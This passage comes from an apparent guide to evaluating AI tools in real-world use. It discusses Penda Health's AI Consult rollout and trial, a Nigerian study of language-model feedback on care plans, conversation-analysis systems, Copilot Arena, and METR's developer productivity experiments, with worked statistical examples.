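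The physician panel found lower error rates, which suggests that Penda's clinicians did more than clear alerts. But the panel was also working from notes, so it couldn't have spotted an invented blood pressure reading.

A better check is to take a random sample of cleared alerts and look for evidence outside the note. The laboratory can confirm whether it received a new test order, and the pharmacy can confirm whether it dispensed a different medicine. During a follow-up call, someone can ask the patient whether a measurement was taken or advice was given. If most cleared alerts match a real change in care, the left-in-red rate is a reasonable proxy. If many don't, managers should stop scoring individuals on it.

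### Watching and asking

Penda's staff discovered AI Consult's slow responses by following clinicians through their normal work at every clinic. Engineers could have found the delay in the server's records, but they first had to know that it mattered. A ten-second wait that is harmless in an overnight report is serious when a patient is standing up to leave.

Conversations with clinicians revealed a habit of writing notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, which meant that warnings came too late. In the log, these warnings look the same as ones that a clinician read and ignored. Penda coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, which was a major change for some of them, so the rollout tested a new way of working as well as a new tool.

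Interviews can also correct an overly positive picture from logged data. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) studied version 1 of AI Consult. Clinicians rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. The researchers also spoke with 42 staff at eight clinics. They chose clinics with high and low use of the tool, then selected staff at random. They went through the consultation step by step with seven people, interviewed 25, and discussed the findings with ten managers.

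The staff mostly liked the tool, but they described faults that the ratings had not revealed. Four said it misidentified medicines, for example by mistaking a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Others said it suggested drugs they couldn't get in Kenya, or that it stalled when the internet connection failed. Ratings can miss such faults because people who press the thumbs-up button for useful answers may not rate the others.

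The interviews also helped explain why clinicians didn't use the tool in many visits, even as its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. A log can't show whether a clinician forgot about the tool, distrusted it or thought the case too simple. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians often skipped it when they felt confident. Because confident people can be wrong, the researchers recommended that such tools run automatically, as version 2 does.

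Some benefits occur outside the software. Thirteen people said the tool saved time they used to spend seeking a colleague's opinion, which one described as walking from room to room. Nine thought it might lengthen consultations. A log of consultation times would include the extra typing, but it might not include the walk and would miss the time saved for the colleague.

Evaluators can learn more about a single decision with a think-aloud session, in which a person describes what she notices, expects and doubts as she works. This could help explain why Penda's clinicians only partly followed so much of the advice. Thinking aloud is awkward in front of a patient, so the evaluator might instead go through a recorded case with the clinician immediately afterwards. Explaining each step also slows people down and may make them more careful, so these sessions are unsuitable for measuring speed or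 error rates.

Diaries are better for events that an observer would have to wait weeks to see. At the end of a shift, each worker might note one output that helped, one they ignored and any workaround they used. The entries have to be short or people will stop writing them. Even then, tired people forget things, and they remember frustrating failures more easily than routine successes.

Interviews depend on memory too, and people tend to give neater reasons than they had at the time. Asking about a particular case from the log helps. If an interviewer asks a clinician whether she trusts the tool, she will probably answer in general terms. She may remember that the alternative was out of stock if the interviewer shows her a prescription she kept on Tuesday despite a red alert.

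### How being watched changes behaviour

People often work differently when they know someone is observing them (the Hawthorne effect). A clinician with an evaluator in the room may read every alert, follow advice she would normally question, or avoid a shortcut she uses every day. Agweyu and colleagues expected little of this in their study of version 1, because they reviewed old records of routine visits. This is an advantage of logs, provided people don't feel watched by the logging itself.

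Evaluators can check how much an observer changes people's behaviour by comparing logs from the same people's observed and unobserved shifts. Suppose clinicians resolve 70% of red alerts when an observer is present and 50% otherwise, with similar patients. Then 70% is a poor estimate of how often they resolve alerts in normal use. But the observer's notes may still show why clinicians left the other 30% unresolved, since those obstacles persisted even when clinicians were being watched.

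It also helps if the observer isn't a manager and stays long enough for people to get used to her. Obong'o and colleagues used interviewers from PATH, a health organisation separate from Penda. Staff may still have been polite about their employer's tool, but they would probably have been more guarded with a manager who assigns their shifts.

Tracking personal scores is also a form of observation, and it continues after a visiting observer leaves. Penda's 20% left-in-red rate comes from clinicians who knew that managers were tracking it. If Penda stopped the coaching, the rate might rise again, so an organisation that copies only the software shouldn't expect the same result.

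*SWE-chat* is valuable because it links full conversations to the code that came out of them, which almost nobody else can do. But its programmers had chosen to publish their sessions, which may have made them more careful about what they typed, and they were early adopters of coding agents. Programmers at a typical company may accept code at quite different rates.

### Analysing conversations in bulk

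Companies that run chatbots have far more conversations than anyone could read, and many contain private information. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio in 2024 to study how people use its Claude models without analysts reading individual chats. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, because a very specific description could identify someone. Analysts can then see, for example, how many conversations are about debugging websites.

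This can reveal uses that nobody thought to test. But the privacy protections remove small groups, so they may hide a serious fault that affects only a handful of people. A model can also misread a conversation, so the company still needs to check the model's summaries on cases where the company knows the right answer.

Later projects have used the same approach to study work. Anthropic's Economic Index matches conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks and estimates whether people delegate a task to Claude or work through it with Claude. This comes closer to in-the-wild evaluation than a list of topics does, but it describes only what happened in the chat.

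Evaluators usually can't see what a person does with an output. Someone who asks for a contract clause and then closes the window may have sent the clause to a client, rewritten it or given up. Even a message of thanks shows only that she was satisfied before she used the answer. Schwartz and Waters similarly argue that, to judge the harm from an AI system's false statements, an organisation needs to know whether users correct them or copy them into other documents.

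The gap matters for productivity estimates. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude examine 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that AI cut the time by about 80%. But they left out work outside the conversation, including the time people spent checking the answers. If a task would have taken 60 minutes without AI and took 12 with the chatbot, 30 minutes of checking would reduce the saving from 80% to 30%.

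*SWE-chat* shows that someone who had only the conversations, without a link to the finished work, wouldn't know how much code people threw away. A language model read the conversations and rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success, yet about 40% of the code that agents wrote never reached a commit. Both findings can be right, since a programmer may ask for several versions and keep the best.

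Even this dataset may miss sessions that people abandoned before the software captured them. The average success rating was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions were missing and deserved a score of zero.

Most work leaves a less complete record than programming does. An office could compare a chatbot's draft with the letter it sent, if its consent for logging covers both. Where there is no final document to compare, the evaluator can contact a random sample of users the next day and ask whether they used the answer, what they changed and how long they spent checking it. A hundred replies would be less precise than a million transcripts, but they would cover what users did with the answer, which the transcripts leave out.

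## Comparing work done with and without the model

In the randomised trial of AI Consult, about 98% of patients got through the next 14 days without treatment failure, whether or not their clinicians had the tool. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so an evaluator who followed only the patients whose clinicians had the tool would have credited it with their recovery.

Comparing results before and after a launch is risky because the seasons change, staff gain experience, and managers often introduce a tool together with extra training. Comparing keen users with colleagues who avoid the tool is also risky, since the keen users may already have been better at their jobs. Evaluators can avoid both problems by randomly choosing who gets the tool and following both groups over the same period. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured.

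### What to randomise

| Unit | Example | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Chance decides, patient by patient, whether the tool comments | Differences in workers' skill cancel out | Workers carry habits from one condition to the other |
| Worker | Half the clinicians have the tool | Each worker stays in one condition | Colleagues talk, and one worker's cases resemble each other |
| Team | One support team has the tool and another doesn't | People who share work stay together | There are fewer groups to compare |
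| Site | Half the clinics have the tool | Managers can change the whole workflow | Sites are few and may differ a lot |

Randomising cases is in theory the best method, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has used it with programmers' tasks. But people still apply what they learned from a tool when they work without it. If AI Consult has flagged a missing blood pressure reading ten times, the clinician will probably start measuring every patient's blood pressure, including in the comparison group.

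Suppose clinicians make errors in 40% of visits on their own and 32% with the tool. If they keep half the improvement when the tool is off, they make errors in 36% of those visits, and the evaluator measures a gain of 4 points instead of 8. Habits can also make a benefit look larger than it is, as in the earlier example of the junior programmer who became worse at fixing bugs alone.

Both Penda studies therefore randomised clinicians. The later one is a cluster-randomised trial, which assigned all of a clinician's patients to the same arm. This doesn't completely prevent habits from spreading, because clinicians in the same building talk to each other. In Korom and colleagues' survey after the rollout, one clinician described better notes having "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

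Randomising whole clinics would stop most of that, and it may be the only sensible choice when a tool changes how a team works together. But Penda has only 16 clinics, and one supplied 16% of the trial's patients, so chance could easily have produced two very different groups.

### How much each patient counts

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, because she treats them all with the same skills and habits. The hundredth patient of one clinician therefore adds less information than the first patient of another. The design effect measures this loss:

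design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of cases per worker, and *r* is the similarity between one worker's cases, from 0 (no more alike than cases from different workers) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the number of unrelated cases that would be equally informative.

The trial analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinicians, or about 91 each. Assuming *r* is 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, and the effective sample size is roughly 4,900 patients. An analyst who ignored this clustering would report a margin of error that is too small by more than a quarter. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5, which implies an *r* of about 0.006 and an effective sample size of about 6,200.

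Each extra patient per clinician adds less information than the last. The rollout study had about four times as many visits as the trial but a similar number of clinicians, so with an *r* of 0.01 its effective sample size is about 8,400, less than twice the trial's. However long a study runs, its effective sample size cannot exceed the number of workers divided by *r*, which is 10,300 for 103 clinicians. If the trial had randomised the 16 clinics instead, each cluster would have had about 584 patients, and the same *r* would have given an effective sample size of only about 1,400.

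### The rollout: fewer errors in the records

Penda's rollout ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Within each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians access to AI Consult. Some clinicians left before the start, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without it. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. The main comparison covers visits from 1 March, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool, and uses the grades from the blinded physician panel.

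| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors | 95% interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Investigations | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

Adjusting for clinic, patient characteristics and the similarity between visits handled by the same clinician barely changed the results for diagnosis and treatment. But the reduction in history-taking errors shrank to 25%, and the result for investigations was no longer clearly statistically significant.

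During the first month, before Penda started coaching clinicians to act on the alerts, treatment errors were only 4% less common with the tool, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The later gain may therefore be due to the combination of software, coaching and technical fixes.

Korom and colleagues project that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. These figures seem too high because they are based on 400,000 annual visits, roughly Penda's total traffic at the rate seen during the study, and only 60% of that traffic was eligible for the study. Many of the other visits were for things like over-the-counter medicine, where clinicians generally don't write the notes that the tool checks. Counting only eligible visits lowers the estimates to about 13,000 and 17,000.

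Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. The groups also had nearly equal rates of unplanned return visits (6.0% and 6.2%).

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven about patients in the group with the tool and five about patients in the comparison group. Penda's reviewers found no case where the tool's advice had created a new risk. They thought the alerts might have prevented one death in each group. The patient in the comparison group was a young adult with chest pain, for whom the software had logged several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. Evaluators who hide live warnings should consider this case when deciding whether someone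 should monitor those warnings.

OpenAI funded and co-wrote the study and selected the physicians who graded the visits. Blinding those physicians limited the potential for bias, but a result this favourable to OpenAI needed an independent test.

### The trial: better notes, no clear change in outcomes

The trial began enrolling patients on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout ended. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing the trial.

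Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinicians to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them on days 3 and 14. Neither the patients nor the callers knew which group a patient was in. Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event independently, and a third decided if they couldn't agree.

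| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

With the tool, the estimated odds of treatment failure (the number of patients with a failure divided by the number without one) were 23% lower, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. The 95% interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase (0.55 to 1.08). In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, and the interval makes an effect that large unlikely.

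Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. The odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the completeness of the note and the treatment plan were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool as without it.

More specific checks of care were less encouraging. Clinicians used antibiotics correctly in 42% of fever cases with the tool and 46% without it. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment when clinicians had the tool and 24% when they didn't. Neither difference was significant and both groups were small, so these figures don't show that care got worse. But they don't support the idea that better ratings meant better treatment.

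One unplanned analysis found that antibiotics cost about $0.15 less per patient with the tool, while running the model cost $0.04. This is promising, but the comparison leaves out the cost of building the software and supporting its users.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

By the simple count, patients in the group with the tool did slightly worse. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, they did better. This can happen if the groups are unevenly spread across clinics whose patients face different risks. In the following invented example, the tool reduces failures at both clinics:

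| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 75 of 3,000 (2.5%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 83 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The total makes the tool look harmful because most of its patients came from clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem.

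Penda's groups were very uneven in this way. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 with it and 585 without. Agweyu and colleagues don't list treatment failures by clinic, so the explanation in the example is likely but unproven. Differences between clinicians could also contribute. One busy clinician with many failures can greatly affect a simple count, but the adjusted analysis gives her patients less weight.

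The adjusted result, which was the trial's main analysis, deserves more trust. But with only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, it depends on a statistical model to separate the effects of the tool, the clinic and the clinician. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so these are far from 14 independent confirmations.

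Randomising clinicians separately within each clinic makes it less likely that visits with and without the tool will be spread differently across clinics. Penda did this for the rollout, but clinics in one region accounted for 43% of visits with the tool and 34% of visits without it. Penda's clinicians work at more than one clinic and see different numbers of patients, so the analysis still has to account for where each visit took place.

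### Habits left over from the rollout

The trial's comparison group may have had some experience with the tool. According to Obong'o and colleagues, the first version was part of the record system that all Penda staff used. About half of the clinicians then used version 2 during the rollout and learned to avoid some of the errors that trigger red alerts. If the trial randomly assigned clinicians without regard to their earlier groups, roughly half of the comparison clinicians would have had version 2 until the week before the trial.

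If comparison clinicians kept habits from using the tool earlier, the trial would make it look less useful than it is. Suppose the tool prevents 20% of treatment failures, half of the comparison clinicians had used it before, and those clinicians kept half of the benefit. The comparison group would then have 5% fewer failures than clinicians who had never used the tool, and the trial would measure a reduction of about 16% instead of 20%. Leftover habits could therefore obscure a modest effect, but probably not a large one. The clear difference in the quality of notes also suggests that the groups were still working differently.

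Agweyu and colleagues discuss clinicians sharing ideas during the trial, but they don't list habits carried over from the rollout as a limitation. Someone with the assignment lists from both studies could check for an effect of those habits by seeing whether comparison clinicians who had used version 2 differed from those who hadn't. Exposure during the trial seems to have been minor. A configuration error briefly gave some comparison clinicians the tool, affecting 45 visits, and the researchers excluded 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups.

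### The sample that a modest gain would need

To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a failure rate of *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many unrelated patients:

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The last two columns below allow for a design effect of 1.9, with 91 patients per clinician.

| Change in treatment failure | Unrelated patients, both groups | Actual patients | Clinicians |
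|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 4,600 | 8,800 | 100 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 21,600 | 41,000 | 450 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 146,000 | 278,000 | 3,050 |

The first row is close to the trial's target of 9,000 patients and 100 clinicians. The second matches the trial's best estimate of the effect, 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. To detect that gain, Penda would have needed other clinic networks to join. Running the trial for longer wouldn't have been enough, because the patients of 103 clinicians can never count for more than 10,300 independent patients if *r* is 0.01, or about 17,000 if it is 0.006.

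Deaths and hospital admissions are more objective than treatment failure, but they are much rarer. Two outside academics calculated that detecting a modest difference in them could take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

### From fewer errors to fewer failures

The two Penda studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because a real reduction in errors could have too small an effect on treatment failures to detect easily. Suppose clinicians make a treatment error in half of visits and 2% of patients have a treatment failure. Even if every failure followed an error, only 4% of the visits with errors would end in failure. In the rollout, about 7 fewer visits in 100 had a treatment error. If those errors were typical, avoiding them would prevent at most 0.28 failures per 100 patients, and detecting that would take about 73,000 unrelated patients.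 The true effect would be smaller, since some patients get worse even after good treatment.

The trial's best estimate, 0.5 fewer failures per 100 patients, is larger than this maximum. The tool may prevent errors that are more dangerous than average, which is the purpose of the red alerts, or it may also improve diagnoses. Part of the estimate could be due to chance.

Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, explains in the University of Birmingham's announcement that many conditions in primary care clear up on their own. Some benefits of treatment also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, so the trial couldn't measure that benefit when a clinician started the right treatment.

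Poor care can improve some outcome measures. In the rollout, 7.9% of patients who received medicines the physicians judged inappropriate later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they wanted. A tool that discouraged unnecessary antibiotics might therefore lead more patients to seek care elsewhere, and an evaluator who counted those visits as failures would rate the tool lower for giving good advice.

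### Two care plans for every patient

Another possibility is that the records improved more than the care did. The Nigerian study *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* helps test this because it compared reviewers who had met the patients with reviewers who had only read about them.

For each patient, a community health worker in Kano wrote one care plan before seeing a language model's feedback and another afterward. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economic trials, lists the model as o1-mini, an OpenAI model from September 2024. A physician then examined and treated the same patient without seeing either plan, and later reviewed both plans without being told which was which.

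Every patient had both an assisted and an unassisted plan, so differences between patients and between health workers cancelled out, and a small study could be fairly precise. But nobody received the care in either plan, so the study has no patient outcomes to compare. The researchers randomised only the order in which physicians read the plans. This order mattered because physicians tended to be harsher on the first plan they read. For almost four weeks, a software error always put the unassisted plan first, so the researchers used only the last 491 of 660 visits for the physicians' ratings.

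A first draft also differs slightly from work done without a model. Health workers may take less care when they know feedback is coming, and anyone may spot a mistake on a second look. A third version, written after a simple request to check the plan again, would have shown how much of any change came from the model.

The health workers said after 95% of visits that the feedback had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had seen the patients mostly disagreed. They found that slightly fewer assisted plans than unassisted plans were missing medicines (36% compared with 38%), but that the assisted plans included more tests that were unlikely to be useful. They judged the two plans equally harmful for 51% of patients, and for the rest they preferred the assisted plan only slightly more often than the unassisted one.

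Three academic physicians then reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, with two of them rating each case:

| Reviewers | Plans with an error before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| On-site physicians, all patients with valid ratings | 64% | 63% |
| On-site physicians, the 59 patients | 93% | 90% |
| Academic physicians, the same 59 patients | 63% | 48% |

Only the academic physicians saw a clear improvement. The researchers had picked the 59 cases because the on-site physicians had rated the first plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between the plans, so these percentages don't describe ordinary patients. The academic physicians may have been right, since they had more training. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic physicians expected more benefit than the on-site physicians did from the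 extra care the model recommended. The on-site physicians may have known that this care wouldn't work for a particular patient, or may have underestimated a long-term risk.

Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a plan. After feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative. They ordered more tests for urinary infections and anaemia, but nearly all the extra tests were negative, and they found no more cases overall.

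The advice itself was part of the problem. Of the model's recommendations, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's own plan. Among those that health workers followed, the share was 58%, so the workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good ones.

Both Penda studies relied on physicians reading records, as the academic reviewers in Kano did. This makes it more plausible that some of AI Consult's measured benefit is an improvement in the notes, but doesn't prove it, because Penda's clinicians have more clinical training and used a different model, which reviewed their work during the visit.

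### When a process measure can be the main result

Process measures respond faster than outcomes and need fewer cases, so evaluators will often want to use one as their main result. Agweyu and colleagues call it an open question which outcome suits a tool that covers all of primary care.

A process measure is a reasonable choice if earlier research has shown that the step in care it measures helps patients. If a tool gets more people with dangerously high blood pressure onto an effective drug, the evaluator doesn't need another trial to show that the drug prevents strokes. No such research shows that a comprehensive note helps patients. The evaluator should also choose a measure that people can't improve just by writing differently. A pharmacy's record that it dispensed the right dose is better evidence than a treatment plan that mentions the right dose, particularly when the tool being tested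 comments on the plan.

Even a good process measure leaves out side effects, such as longer visits or unnecessary tests. The evaluator should still record deaths, admissions and other serious harms, and explain that finding no difference in them in a small study doesn't show that the tool is safe. For AI Consult, a sensible main measure might have been the share of patients who received the correct treatment for a few common, serious conditions, confirmed from laboratory and pharmacy records. That measure would capture less of the tool's overall effect than treatment failure does, but a trial of Penda's size might be able to detect a change in it.

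### Comparing two models conversation by conversation

If an organisation has already decided to use AI and wants to know which model is better, it can randomly assign cases to the models. This works well because workers who don't know which model they are using are less likely to develop different habits for each.

In *Repurposing the scientific literature with vision-language models*, Alyakin, Stryker and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with CNS-Obsidian, a fairly small model they had trained on articles from three neurosurgery journals. After seeing a patient, clinicians in the neurosurgery department of a New York hospital could upload an image with a short summary and ask for possible diagnoses. The software randomly chose a model for each conversation without revealing which one.

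| | CNS-Obsidian | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 32 | 38 |
| Clinician rated the answer helpful | 41% | 58% |
| List included the correct diagnosis | 59% | 66% |

The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the researchers' model, CNS-Obsidian, was "non-inferior" to GPT-4o, as they conclude. To show that, they would have had to set the largest acceptable shortfall in advance and then rule out anything worse. The 95% interval for the difference in helpfulness runs from about 40 points in GPT-4o's favour to 6 points in CNS-Obsidian's, so CNS-Obsidian could have been far worse. GPT-4o also decided whether each list of diagnoses, including its own, contained the correct one. Its lists tended to be longer, which gave them more chances to include the right answer.

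The models' benchmark ranking depended on who wrote the questions. CNS-Obsidian roughly matched GPT-4o on questions that GPT-4o had generated from the journals, and beat it on questions generated by Claude. On questions that neurosurgeons had written for exam preparation, GPT-4o scored 66% and CNS-Obsidian 47%. The clinicians' ratings also favored GPT-4o, but 70 conversations are too few to establish which model is better, and the hospital used an earlier version of CNS-Obsidian than the one with the best benchmark scores.

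The clearest finding may be that clinicians rarely used either model, which a benchmark of medical knowledge could not have revealed. They started a conversation for only about 7% of the department's 959 consultations in those three months. Alyakin and colleagues suspect that specialists would rather have software that reduces their workload than a chatbot that needs photographs and typing.

### Two suggestions side by side

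Showing both models' answers to the same person removes even the differences between cases. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this through a free extension for a popular code editor. As a programmer types, two models each suggest how to continue the code, and the suggestions appear one above the other in random order. The programmer can press Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, which counts as a vote, or ignore both and keep typing.

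The researchers collected 11,604 votes on ten models from 1,642 users over three months. They turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model *i* a strength *β*ᵢ and sets the chance that it beats model *j* at

*e*^*β*ᵢ / (*e*^*β*ᵢ + *e*^*β*ⱼ)

A model whose strength is 0.4 higher than its rival's should therefore win about 60% of the votes between them.

The ranking barely correlated with those from three standard coding benchmarks (0.10, −0.10 and −0.15, where 1 means the same order). It correlated better, at 0.62, with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. But each comparison covered at most ten models, so even 0.62 is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true one of 0.6. This is a good reason to distrust small differences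 on coding benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks are useless.

The votes suggest that differences in the tasks may explain the disagreement. Only 18% of the work consisted of the algorithm puzzles common in benchmarks. When Chi and colleagues compared votes on such puzzles with votes on website and server code, 31% of the win rates between pairs of models differed substantially. Only 7% did when they compared Python with other programming languages. A company choosing a benchmark should therefore probably care more about whether the tasks resemble its own than about which programming language they use.

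A vote in the editor is still a quick judgement. The median programmer took seven seconds, which is too short to find most bugs. Users voted on well under 1% of the suggestions, and they were less likely to accept either suggestion in a pair when they waited longer. The software showed both suggestions only when the slower one was ready, which made the comparison of quality fairer but hid a disadvantage that a slow model would have in a real product.

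*Programming by Chat* (2026) describes a later shift in coding tools from short completions to conversations and agents that carry out longer tasks. *BigCodeArena* (2025) adapted the paired method by letting people run both programs before choosing, which should reveal more faults. But it extends Chatbot Arena and doesn't run in the programmer's own editor, so it loses some of the realism that made Copilot Arena valuable.

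None of these comparisons between models includes people working without AI. A model could win every vote and still slow programmers down, if reading two suggestions takes longer than writing the line. An evaluator could test this by turning off suggestions for a randomly chosen group of programmers for a few weeks, if enough of them agreed to work without the tool.

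## When no clean comparison group can be found

A randomised comparison needs some work to happen without the tool, but people may refuse to give up a popular tool. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to repeat its trial with programmers. So many avoided working without AI that METR no longer trusted the result.

### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on those projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, usually of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks and reported their own working times. When allowed AI, they mostly used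 the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The simple averages show a larger slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues could correct for this because the developers made their forecasts before the coin flip.

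These models are long out of date, and the result never applied to all programming, since the projects averaged over a million lines of code and their developers knew them unusually well. The paper also warned that people who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to sign up, a problem that became much bigger in the next experiment.

### How the follow-up broke down

In the second experiment, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) called the experiment's data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

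The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. Several things could have distorted these figures:

| What happened | Likely effect on the measured speed-up |
|---|---|
| Developers who didn't want to do half their work without AI declined to take part | Too small |
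| 30% to 50% of developers withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI | Too small |
| METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too small, because low pay gave people less reason to accept working without AI |
| Some developers left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI | Probably too small, if these were the tasks where AI helps most |
| Developers did other work while an agent was running | Unclear, because it depends on which hours they counted |
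| The quality of the finished work differed with and without AI | Unclear |

METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. That seems right for the time these developers save, but time saved isn't the same as value. Some developers said they now chose different tasks to suit AI, and some of those tasks may not have been worth doing before.

Developers were 19% slower with AI in the first results, and those who returned were 18% faster less than a year later. The models had certainly improved, and METR thinks a larger speed-up is likely. But the two results are hard to compare, because only ten of the 16 developers came back, for a third of the pay, and those ten were still willing to work without AI. The two intervals also overlap.

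### How withheld tasks shrink the gain

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. Eighty are ordinary ones that take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI. The other 20 suit AI very well and take 4 hours by hand but only 1 hour with AI. The measured saving depends on which tasks she submits:

| Tasks submitted | Total hours without AI | Total hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 240 | 172 | 28% |
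| The 80 ordinary tasks and 10 of the others | 200 | 162 | 19% |
| Only the 80 ordinary tasks | 160 | 152 | 5% |

The coin flip still produces a fair comparison, but only for the tasks the developer submits. Recruiting more developers who behave like her would make the estimate more precise, but it would still exclude the tasks they don't submit.

Tasks that people abandon after the coin flip distort the result more, because the finished tasks then differ between the two conditions. Suppose she submits all 100 tasks and the coin sends 40 ordinary and 10 AI-suited ones to each condition. Without AI, she finishes only the ordinary ones, which take 2 hours on average. With AI, she finishes all 50 in an average of 1.72 hours. The measured saving is 14%, half the true figure.

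The estimated effect can even have the wrong sign. If the AI-suited tasks took 20 hours by hand and 3 hours with AI, her average with AI would be 2.12 hours, and AI would seem to slow her down by 6%, even though it would save 62% of the time across all her tasks. Adjusting for forecasts of each task's difficulty, as METR did in 2025, would correct part of this error. One developer in the follow-up finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

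Nobody can say exactly how much METR's figures would change if the withheld tasks were included. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blog post that reanalyses the published data, finds an overall speed-up of 6%. The speed-up was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, which is consistent with the idea that the withheld tasks would have shown larger gains.

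TFD also estimated a speed-up of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones had unusually large gains. This figure depends heavily on the one developer who seemed to gain most (25%). The assumption about tasks also looks too strong, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, and the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. TFD presents the 20% as a rough exploration, not a best guess.

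### Repairing the experiment

METR considered paying more and running shorter, more intensive experiments, since people may be more willing to give up AI for a week than for months. It also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop developers from choosing tasks with the coin flip in mind, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise.

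Another option is to give everyone the same task, so that nobody can withhold it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had AI, randomly assigned as either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

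People who refuse to work without AI might be willing to join such a study. Counting only active human time also makes it clearer which hours to count when an agent is running. But the pilot measures how much a newer model improves on an older one, so it can't show how either compares with no AI. It also covers a single, well-defined task, and a speed-up there may not carry over to work where much of the effort goes into deciding what to do.

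### Staggered rollout

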